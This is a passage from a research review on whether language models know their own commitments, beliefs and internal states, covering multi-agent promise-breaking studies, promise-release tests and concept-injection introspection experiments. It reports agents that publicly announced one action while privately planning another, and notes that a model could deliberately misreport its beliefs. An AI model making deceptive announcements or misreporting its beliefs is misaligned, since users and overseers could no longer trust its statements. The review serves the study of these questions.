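In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 choose their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. The rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude never broke one in a game where the group's reward depended on whichever member worked least, but broke 61.9% in a game where somebody had to volunteer. Llama's rate reached 98.6% in a game about visiting a crowded bar.

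In the conditions with the most broken announcements, agents had already stated in their private plans, more than 90% of the time, that they intended to deviate. These agents had not forgotten their announcements or drifted from them. Their plans, unlike their announcements, predicted their actions fairly well. A researcher who treated the announcements as failed predictions would wrongly conclude that the agents knew little about what they would do.

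An agent can become more honest without keeping more promises, as happened in groups that mixed Claude with GPT-5.2. In the first round of the dining game, both models announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they announced the expensive dish and ordered it, but each diner still gained only $2. They had changed their announcements to match their behaviour, as the gambler does when he predicts what he will do instead of making a resolution.

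### Reported beliefs and later actions

Beliefs also commit a system to acting on them. If a model reports a 30% chance that a patient is ill and then acts as if the chance were 80%, either the report or the action needs explaining.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared models' reported probabilities with their decisions in four medical tasks. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition, then asked it in a separate conversation to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. Suppose the model reports 30% for two patients but diagnoses the condition in only one. If the patients it diagnoses are ill more often than others with the same reported probability, its decisions contain information missing from its reports.

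Yamin and colleagues found such extra information in all 16 combinations of model and task. To see how much it mattered, they predicted patients' true conditions from the reported probabilities alone and then from the probabilities and decisions together. Adding the decisions reduced the average error by 15% for Llama 4 Scout but by only about 5% or 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of GPT-5. The strongest models' reports therefore seem to be good but incomplete summaries of what guides their decisions. Yamin and colleagues warn that a model could pass their tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

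*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang et al., 2026) looked for a similar gap in a simple maze, where the model gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Over 3,194 decisions, the researchers used probes to estimate where the model believed it was, and its choices to estimate which positions it preferred. They then calculated how much value it lost by not choosing the best move given that belief. This loss fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, even though the probes recovered its position less accurately after reasoning. Reasoning seems to have helped more by improving how the model used its information than by improving the information itself.

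These estimates are rough, because the model of the AI's preferences predicted only 45% of the moves it made after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Some individual cases are clearer. In three, the AI correctly reported in a separate query that a wall blocked its way, but still walked into it.

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning to see which move it would make if it had to choose immediately. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions where the model wrote down its choice, the preference had almost always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens. The model may therefore have already formed an intention when it wrote down its decision.

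In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models failed to turn accurate beliefs into the best moves, even when they had stated those beliefs themselves. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports more favourable results. It treats a model's belief about a case as a single number and tests how well this accounts for the model's responses to many different prompts. It concludes that belief is a useful concept for predicting the behaviour of highly capable models, at least in the settings it covers.

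A system that acts against its beliefs may still know what they are, just as Sartre's gambler knows what he resolved to do. But even an accurate report of its beliefs or promises may then give users little help in predicting what it will do next.

### Four tests

A commitment has features that the mere pull of an earlier answer lacks, and each of them suggests a test.

| Feature of a commitment | Test | Have researchers run it? |
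|---|---|---|
| It has a definite content | Can the system list its commitments correctly? | Partly, with promises and rules that other people wrote |
| Only some people or reasons can end it | Does the system distinguish release from drift? | Yes for promised actions, but not for promises to stand by a claim |
| It can be breached | Does the system notice a breach without a prompt? | Partly, in short explanations of single decisions |
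| It belongs to someone | Does the system respond differently when the same words come from someone else? | Yes, but with false attributions |

### Listing a promise and letting it go

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested six models in a simulated workplace chat. A colleague, Alice, asks the assistant to do something later, such as book a room once the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do so in a reply the researchers wrote. In most versions, somebody then tries to cancel the promise. Alice can release the assistant from it, and so can anyone she has named to decide for her, but other colleagues cannot. The table leaves out managers, whose authority is less clear-cut, and shows how often each model made three kinds of mistake when it had no instructions about who could cancel.

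| Model | Dropped a promise nobody had cancelled | Dropped it without checking when someone without authority spoke | Carried it out after Alice had cancelled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 18% | 69% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 19% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 61% | 39% |
| gpt-6-luna | 36% | 58% | 8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 64% | 0% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 17% | 28% | 0% |

Some of the cases counted as drift in the first column were reasonable. For example, one kind of request left out the text the assistant was supposed to post, and three of the models asked for it. Llama dropped promises about equally often whether or not someone without authority had spoken, so it seems to have been forgetting them rather than giving in to that person. Qwen3.5-9B often acknowledged Alice's cancellation and then booked the room anyway a few turns later. The two models in the bottom rows never booked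 the room after Alice cancelled, but they often dropped a promise because another colleague told them to.

A paragraph explaining who could cancel a promise reduced gpt-6.1-sol's rate of the second mistake from 28% to 1%. But Qwen3.5-9B still carried out cancelled promises, because being given the rule did not improve its recall of what had happened.

Wei and colleagues then gave five of the models a ledger in which to record promises and any changes to them. Gemma recorded every valid release, and the share of released promises it still carried out fell from 53% to 4%. (These figures include releases by people Alice had named.) But without the paragraph about who could cancel a promise, the models recorded 42% to 85% of invalid cancellations as valid. gpt-6-luna handled 83% of cases correctly with both the ledger and the paragraph, and 49% with the paragraph alone. A ledger can therefore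 help a model know its commitments, but only if the model understands what ends them.

The ledger is only a partial test of listing, because the researchers wrote the entry for the original promise. *StateWise* (2026) tested listing more fully in Llama-3.1-8B, though with rules set by the user rather than the model's own promises. In conversations where the user sometimes withdrew rules, the model followed 79% of those still in force. When it had to write out the current rules before answering, its list was correct only 0.3% of the time, and it followed the rules less well. A list with one small error presumably counted as wrong, so the 0.3% figure may understate how much the model had kept track of.

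The same Llama model showed the opposite pattern in Wei and colleagues' experiment. It recorded 97% of valid releases in its ledger but still carried out 24% of the released promises. Because a model can follow rules it cannot list or fail to act on changes it has recorded, a test of self-knowledge should check both the list and the behaviour.

Keeping a promise also requires acting at the right time. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests whether agents carry out a user's deferred tasks during a simulated week of other activities. The best agent, based on GPT-5.4, had an F1 score of 65.1%, which falls when an agent misses a task or acts at the wrong moment.

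To test whether a model treats a promise to stand by a claim as binding, researchers could run the station conversation with and without the sentence "I will stand by that unless you show me a source". If the model gives up 1874 equally often either way when the user merely insists, the promise had no effect. If the promise makes the model hold firm against insistence but not against the local history, the model has treated the promise as binding on its stated terms. Ma and colleagues compared models' responses to evidence and to bare disagreement, but their models had not first promised anything.

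### Noticing a breach

If a model understands that it is breaking a promise, it might mention this without being asked. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, another model rated 20,428 explanations that models gave for actions that broke their promises. On the five-point scale, the lowest score meant that the explanation never mentioned the promise, and the highest meant that it reasoned strategically about breaking it. For most of the models, most explanations scored low.

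The models may have noticed more than they wrote, because the prompt called for only brief reasoning. They also had little reason to mention the announcement if they did not regard it as theirs. In *When Agents Lie*, the announcements were the agents' own, but the final prompt included both the private plan and the announcement, so an agent that mentioned the difference between them had help noticing it.

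An apology from an AI system does not necessarily show that it has recognised a breach. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested apologies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by exploiting the other, but both do better by cooperating than by exploiting each other. They told four commercial models how the previous round had gone, let them apologise, and then let them choose again. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after both players had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 apologised after the other player had exploited it, and then went on exploiting even when its opponent cooperated.

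A better test would start with a promise the model had made freely, give the model an unrelated task that required breaking it, and check whether the model mentioned the conflict. The test should also include tasks that only seem to require breaking the promise. Otherwise, a model that apologises constantly would appear to notice every breach.

### The same words from someone else

Perry changed what he did when he realised that the torn sack was his own. Similarly, a system that knows its commitments should treat "I will stand by 1874" differently depending on whether it or another system made the promise.

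*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) gave models moral questions and a position they had not originally preferred, and attributed it to the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o adopted the position 91% of the time when the prompt described it as GPT-4o's own earlier judgment, 44% when the prompt described it as the user's and 17% when the prompt described it as another AI's. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 80%, 61% and 49%. The effect was much weaker in newer models.

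In *Who Flips?* (2026), models saw an argument against an answer they had just given. They changed the answer 7.1 percentage points more often, on average, when the prompt said they had produced the argument themselves in an earlier session. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), which studied models that check other systems' work, found that telling models who wrote the work made little difference, but that they judged work more leniently when they had actually produced it earlier in the conversation.

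The label was misleading in both studies where labels mattered. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, the models had not held the position attributed to them, so the 91% shows that GPT-4o was ready to commit itself to whatever position the prompt said was its own. If it had known what it was committed to, it would have rejected the attribution. The weaker effect in newer models could mean that they recognise false attributions better, or that they are less inclined to stay consistent.

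Researchers could separate these explanations by using both true and false labels for who made a promise. A model that knows its commitments should keep a promise it made even if the user attributes it to another system, and should refuse to be bound by another system's promise even if the user calls it the model's own. Most of the models in Wu's experiment passed a simpler version of this test by rejecting false reports of which response they had just chosen.

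## Looking inside the network for self-monitoring

A model that rejects a false claim about what it said earlier may only have reread the transcript. Researchers can rule this out by changing the model's activations but not the text. If the model then reports the change correctly, the information must have come from inside the network. The best-known experiments of this kind use concept injection, in which researchers add a vector representing a concept to a model's activations and ask whether the model notices.

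### How concept injection works

Jack Lindsey introduced the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He first computed a vector for each of 50 randomly chosen words. For "bread", he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer just before it replied. (A network processes text in a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before.) He then subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words, which left mostly what was specific to bread.

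Next, he told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials. He asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. While the model read the question and replied, he changed its activations at that layer to

*h′ = h + αv*

where *h* is the original activations, *v* is the concept vector and *α* is the strength of the injection. Weak injections often go unnoticed, and strong ones can take over the reply. With "vegetables" injected strongly, for example, one reply included the words "fruits and vegetables are good for me".

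A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed an injected thought, named the right concept and stayed coherent. It also had to report the thought before writing the word for the concept, since otherwise it could have learned of the thought from its own output. In one failed trial, the model denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and only then reported a thought about amphitheaters.

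Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected at the best strength and in the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. The released Claude models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. A "yes" from Opus 4.1 was therefore informative, but most injections did not produce one. The result depended on explaining the set-up to the model. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

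Successful replies often included details that nobody could check, such as a claim that the thought felt artificial. Lindsey warns that models may have made up these details. The experiment tests only whether the model noticed the injection and whether it named the concept.

### Disowning a word

Users of some systems can write part of an assistant's reply, so the model's side of a conversation may contain words it did not generate. Lindsey used this to test whether models check such words against their own earlier activations. He showed a model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply. He then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident.

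He then repeated the test but injected the "bread" vector while the model was reading the sentence, before the inserted reply. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often. It sometimes claimed to have meant the word and invented a reason for it.

The text was the same in both versions, so the different answers must have come from the activations. Injecting an unrelated concept had less effect, and injecting "bread" after the inserted reply did not have a similar effect. Opus 4.1 therefore seems to compare a word in its reply with what it had been preparing to say. The best layer for this test was just past the middle of the network, which suggests that the model uses a different mechanism to detect injected thoughts.

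The model's claim that it had meant "bread" was false, because Lindsey had written the word. The experiment therefore shows what the model's report depends on, but it doesn't show that the report is reliable. Without any tampering, the same check could help a model deny having made a promise that somebody else inserted into its side of the conversation.

### A general push towards "yes"

Lindsey tested whether an injected vector simply makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

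However, counting answers can miss a small effect. If the probability of "yes" rises from 0.01% to 1%, the model will still nearly always say "no". Researchers can detect the change in the logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes Victor Godet's test of this kind on Mistral-22B. Injection raised the score for "yes" by a similar amount whether he asked about injected thoughts or asked "Do you believe that 1+1=3?". *Introspection or entropy?* applies a similar test to other open models and argues that they do not introspect.

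A localisation test avoids the problem. In a comment on *skepticism about introspection in llms*, Godet describes injecting a concept into one of five sentences and asking the model which one. A push towards "yes" cannot help the model choose. Godet also found that a model could detect injections better than chance on a task with no "yes" or "no" answer. Even so, the model might choose an altered sentence only because it stands out, without representing that anyone had altered it.

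*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether noise could explain the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Injecting random noise of the same size instead of the concept vector barely changed the probability of "yes". Injecting a concept also had little effect on questions with obvious answers, but it raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that the model found confusing, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest rise on the question about injection was 39.1 points, but under several prompts the probability changed more on the confusing questions. Some of the effect of injection may therefore come from making the model less certain.

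Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald used stricter comparisons in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the largest open models, and asked the injected models whether a researcher had injected a thought into *another* model. At many layers, the models answered "yes" about as often as when asked about themselves, which suggests that the question's wording biased their answers.

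At other layers, the models said "yes" more often about themselves, but injections still produced some absurd answers. At one setting, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and it said in 16.3% of its coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the same layers, Qwen claimed to have detected an injection in itself more often than it gave any of these answers, so a bias toward "yes" does not explain the whole effect, though it may explain a good part of the raw detection rate.

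*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Uzay Macar and colleagues, provides further evidence that injections don't simply push the model toward answering "yes". If a single direction in the activations produced "yes", moving the activations the opposite way should make "yes" less likely. Macar and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma 3 27B was relatively good at detecting and added the difference between the two concepts in each pair to the model's activations, first in one direction and then in the other. For 23.3% of the pairs, the model reported an injection both times.

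### Noticing that something is wrong, but not what

A model could detect an injection without having access to what the injected thought is about. Lederman and Mahowald argue that this happens in the two large models. At its best layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of coherent trials, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. For Llama, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model claimed to detect anything in the 30 to 50 trials without an injection.

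The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it was "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models had partial access to the content, one would expect at least some wrong guesses to be close, such as "river" for "ocean".

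Lederman and Mahowald also found that when they stopped injecting the concept before the model began its reply, detection rates stayed almost the same, but mentions of the right concept fell sharply, especially for injections at later layers. Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words on average, while right ones could take about 43. The model probably detects something unusual, and the continuing injection then slowly steers its reply towards the right word. If so, naming the concept isn't introspection, because the injection simply makes that word more likely.

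Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. The researchers removed the injection before asking the model which of nine concepts they had injected. They listed the concepts in shuffled order with numbers, and read the model's choice from the probability it gave each number. Under the best prompt, its choices gave about half the information needed to identify the concept. The model gave "programming" a probability of 99.9% when that was the right answer, but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

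Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that traces of the concept persist, not that the model recognises them as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point. Identification was best under a prompt for which detection was no better than chance, which is further evidence that a model can identify an injected concept without detecting the injection.

This matters for reports of uncertainty because a model could hedge for a good reason but be unable to report what it is unsure about. For example, it might detect a conflict between 1874 and 1878 as the year a station opened but register only that something is unusual.

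### An altered network or an unusual prompt?

In Lindsey's main experiment, the model's state was unusual whenever he had injected a concept and normal whenever he had not, so a model that could only detect that something was unusual would have done as well as one that could detect injections. Singh and colleagues separated these possibilities by adding "gaslight" trials, in which they made the prompt unusual without directly altering the activations. They told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, such as sushi, and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

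Lindsey's finding replicated in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B when the only trials were normal ones and injections. When the only possible answers were "injected thought" and "nothing", both models also labelled many gaslight trials as injections. That was perhaps the better of the two answers, since the prompt had tried to plant a concept. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama still performed near chance and often chose injection. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed this version.

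An experiment by Lindsey shows another way that models can keep injected concepts and text apart. He injected an unrelated concept while Claude read a sentence. The model could copy the sentence exactly when asked, and name a word related to the concept when asked what it was thinking about. All the Claude models he tested did both well above chance. But Lindsey's questions specified which kind of information to give, whereas in Singh and colleagues' test, the model had to work out where the unusual concept had come from.

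The disagreement is partly about what counts as introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspective access if the model's report meets Lindsey's criteria. A person who feels feverish knows something about their own state, even if they don't know whether the cause is an infection or a hot room. Singh and colleagues accept that a real self-monitor might not know where its states came from. They object to the more specific claim that models can recognise interventions on their activations, which the evidence from these open models does not support.

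### A signal that does not reach the answer

Some networks contain more information about an injection than their answers show. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found this in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by injecting a concept only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation. They wrote both sides of that exchange, so the injection could not affect the text. They then removed the injection, asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, and started its reply with "The answer is". Any information about the injection had to come from activations stored from the first exchange.

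With no further information in the prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document explaining how later processing can draw on earlier activations and summarising Lindsey's findings. The probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. These are average next-word probabilities, so they do not mean that the model would recognise 39.9% of concepts.

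Results with other prompts cast doubt on the idea that the document taught the model how to introspect. When the researchers asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", average accuracy on trials with and without an injection was 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless filler text. The salience question may be easier, because a model could answer it from the effect of the concept itself. In Llama 3.3 70B, the informative document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Prompts affect whether the signal appears in the answer, but nobody can yet predict which ones will help.

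Pearson-Vogel and colleagues looked for the signal inside the network with the logit lens, which takes the activations at an intermediate layer and calculates which word the model would produce if that were the last layer. The difference between trials with and without an injection appeared from about layer 48 of 64, was greatest around layers 58 to 62, and shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in their larger models. On trials where the model denied detecting anything, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection.

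*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) also fits this pattern, though its results are much less encouraging. Ferrara altered the activations of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked the models whether anything had changed. Their answers distinguished altered from unaltered trials with an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Yet probes on the activations detected the alterations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy in the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated the alteration strength. A model fine-tuned for the task correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered trials, so success on the test was possible.

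In Ferrara's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial that could be scored, but it stated lower confidence in that answer when its activations had been altered. Its stated confidence distinguished trials with altered activations from those without, with an AUROC of 0.647. Altering a model's activations can therefore change its stated confidence without changing its answer about what happened.

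Calling such a signal "hidden knowledge" would go too far, since a probe can read information that the model itself never uses.

### A circuit that says "no" by default

Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 27B turns an injection into an answer. They used a tool that breaks each layer's computation into many separate features, each of which becomes active for some kind of content. Two groups of features mattered most:

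- **Gates**, in later layers, push the model towards answering "no". They are most active when nobody has injected anything.
- **Evidence carriers**, mostly in earlier layers, respond to injections. Each responds to disturbances in particular directions, and together they turn the gates down.

An injection thus activates many weak evidence carriers, which suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer "yes". To test this, the researchers injected concepts but reset the leading gates to their activity without an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' suppressed activity into trials without an injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. Switching off the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the main gate.

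This circuit is more elaborate than a rule that prints a sentence whenever activations are large, because it combines evidence from many directions. It could still be a detector of anything unusual whose output happens to control the word "no". Macar and colleagues did not show that the model uses the same signal in other ways, such as double-checking an answer. Singh and colleagues would count such use as stronger evidence of self-monitoring. It is also unclear how general the circuit is. Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, was critical, but *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* describes a small circuit of attention heads that recurs in three families of models.

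The ability seems to come from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. Macar and colleagues tested the public versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from each stage of its development, and the first with almost no false alarms came after this training. Applying the training to the previous version produced a similar effect, but the effect disappeared when they shuffled the preferences. Training on the better responses alone did not produce it either.

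Other training seems to hold the ability back. Removing the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false alarms also rose from 0% to 7.3%. Detection may have improved because assistants trained to refuse some requests also learn to deny having thoughts or internal states. Macar and colleagues then trained a single vector on 400 concepts to improve detection. On 100 new concepts, it raised detection by about 75 percentage points without any false alarms.

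Training can also make smaller models good at the task. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes training models to detect injections. Singh and colleagues report that one such model, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. According to Macar and colleagues, it also named 71.2% of concepts that its training had not covered, though the training made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. These results show that a model can learn to connect its activations to a report. They are weaker evidence about models without this training, because the training may have created the connection.

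In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reviewed the first year of this research and repeated the main experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection. Models also tend to deny having mental states, which makes the results harder to interpret. The most promising candidates for introspection are closed models, which outsiders cannot test in this way. Shiller therefore argues that researchers inside the companies now need to show that their models differ from the ones tested.

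That conclusion seems fair for rich introspection, such as recognising a particular thought, but there is better evidence for a more limited kind. In several models, an internal disturbance changes the model's answer to a question about its own state more than its answers to comparable questions. But reporting a disturbance that a researcher has just created is very different from reporting an ordinary belief.

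### Predicting which belief is stronger

Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues studied beliefs directly. As Singh and colleagues describe the experiment, a model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France receives text with the false claim that the capital is Rome. The researchers measured how strongly each answer was represented across the network's layers and sorted the measurements for each answer into three levels. They then showed the model 30 examples labelled with these levels and asked it to predict the level for new cases. The model succeeded, and they took this as a sign that models can monitor their own beliefs.

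Singh and colleagues tested whether they could predict the levels without access to those internal states. They trained probes on input embeddings, which are the fixed vectors that a model looks up for each piece of text before processing it. Each probe received only the embeddings of two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome", so its input gave no sign that two beliefs were in conflict. The table shows how often each method predicted the right level. Random guessing among three levels would be right a third of the time.

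| Method | Llama 3 70B: known answer | Llama 3 70B: rival answer | Gemma 3 27B: known answer | Gemma 3 27B: rival answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own predictions | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Probe given "France" and "Rome" | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| Probe given "Paris" and "Rome" | 49% | 57% | 55% | 48% |

The probes did at least as well as the models in every case. Singh and colleagues suspect they relied on simple properties such as how common a name is. A model's training text will mention France far more often than a small country, so its belief about the French capital is probably firmer. Anyone, including the model, could guess this from the country's name.

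The comparison was not quite even, because the probes learned from up to 450 examples and the models were given only 30. That difference would matter for judging which method learns faster, but inferring self-monitoring would still require a task that cannot be solved from the input. The probe results show that the experiment cannot distinguish self-monitoring from use of the names, but they do not prove that the models used the names.

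Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues. In that experiment, Llama 3.1 8B read sentences about right and wrong actions and learned to predict labels based on its own activations. Many of the labels reflected whether the action was wrong, which the model could judge from the sentence. Singh and colleagues shuffled the original labels before training the probe that defined the task, so the new labels still depended on the activations but no longer on the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy then fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the most common label.

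Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also changed the activations by injecting a vector for the rival answer, such as "Rome". The model then predicted a stronger belief in Rome and a weaker belief in Paris. This seems closer to the evidence needed, but the vector may have made the model respond as if "Rome" were more prominent in the text. The model could then have based its prediction on the names, as usual, without using the strength of either belief.

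### Changing confidence without changing the question

A better experiment would alter the strength of a belief, or the model's internal signal of confidence in it, while keeping the text the same. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues came close. They inserted activations recorded after a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence case, and the stated confidence fell. But the answer was already in the text, so the result does not show whether the change also weakened the model's support for that answer. In work on declining questions, the same group showed that such signals can affect choices, but they did not compare those choices with self-reports.

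Suppose a model gives 1874 as a station's opening date in 80 of 100 attempts and reports 80% confidence. Researchers would first look in its activations for one signal that tracks how strongly the model favours 1874 over 1878, and another that tracks its confidence in whatever answer it gives. They would need to use equally obscure questions to find these signals. Otherwise, what looks like a confidence signal might only reflect that small towns are obscure.

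They would then alter one signal at a time, without changing the prompt. To measure the effect on the answer, they would have the model answer the question 100 times. To measure the effect on the self-report, they would insert "1874" as the answer in every case and ask the model how likely that answer was to be right. The table shows what each result would mean.

| Attempts that give 1874 | Stated confidence | What the result would show |
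|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80% | Neither the answer nor the report depends on the altered signal, or the change was too small. |
| 55 | 80% | The report does not draw on the signal that affects the answer. It may come from how hard the question looks. |
| 55 | 55% | The report follows the strength of the belief. Someone who read only the text could not have done this, but the model may have no separate representation of its confidence. |
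| 80 | 55% | The report depends on something separate from the belief, which could be a second-order representation. |

In the last case, the model would be wrong about itself, because it would still favour 1874 as strongly as before. This error would be informative because a separate monitor should be able to misrepresent the state it monitors, much as Armstrong's frightened man mistakes his fear for anger. An accurate report would not show whether the monitor was separate.

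A further experiment could show whether the confidence signal normally carries information about the belief. Researchers would weaken the model's support for 1874 while holding the confidence signal at its original value. If the model then gave 1874 in only 55 attempts but still reported 80%, this would show that its reports normally depend on the belief through that signal. Together with the result in the last row, this would be much stronger evidence of self-monitoring than any experiment has produced so far.

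One alternative would need careful controls. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* names the problem that an intervention can change a self-report without going through the state that the report describes. For example, the altered signal might directly make low numbers or the word "unsure" more likely. The researchers could test for this in several ways:

- Ask how likely the answer is to be *wrong*. The stated number should now rise.
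- Ask how sure a different model would be of the same answer. This number should not change much.
- Ask for unrelated percentages, such as how much of the Earth's surface is water. These should not change either.
- Make random changes to the activations that disturb the model's output just as much. These should not produce the same pattern.

The researchers should also check whether the model acts on the altered confidence, that is, whether it looks up the date more often or gives it up more readily when a user objects. But side effects could spoil the test. When Armstrong removed the direction that carried an earlier answer's influence, many of the models' answers to unrelated questions also changed.

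If the stated confidence did not change, the researchers would still have to try several wordings of the question and examine the intermediate layers. The same document that revealed a signal in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' Qwen model made Llama less accurate, so a single prompt could make a model appear to lack access to its own confidence.
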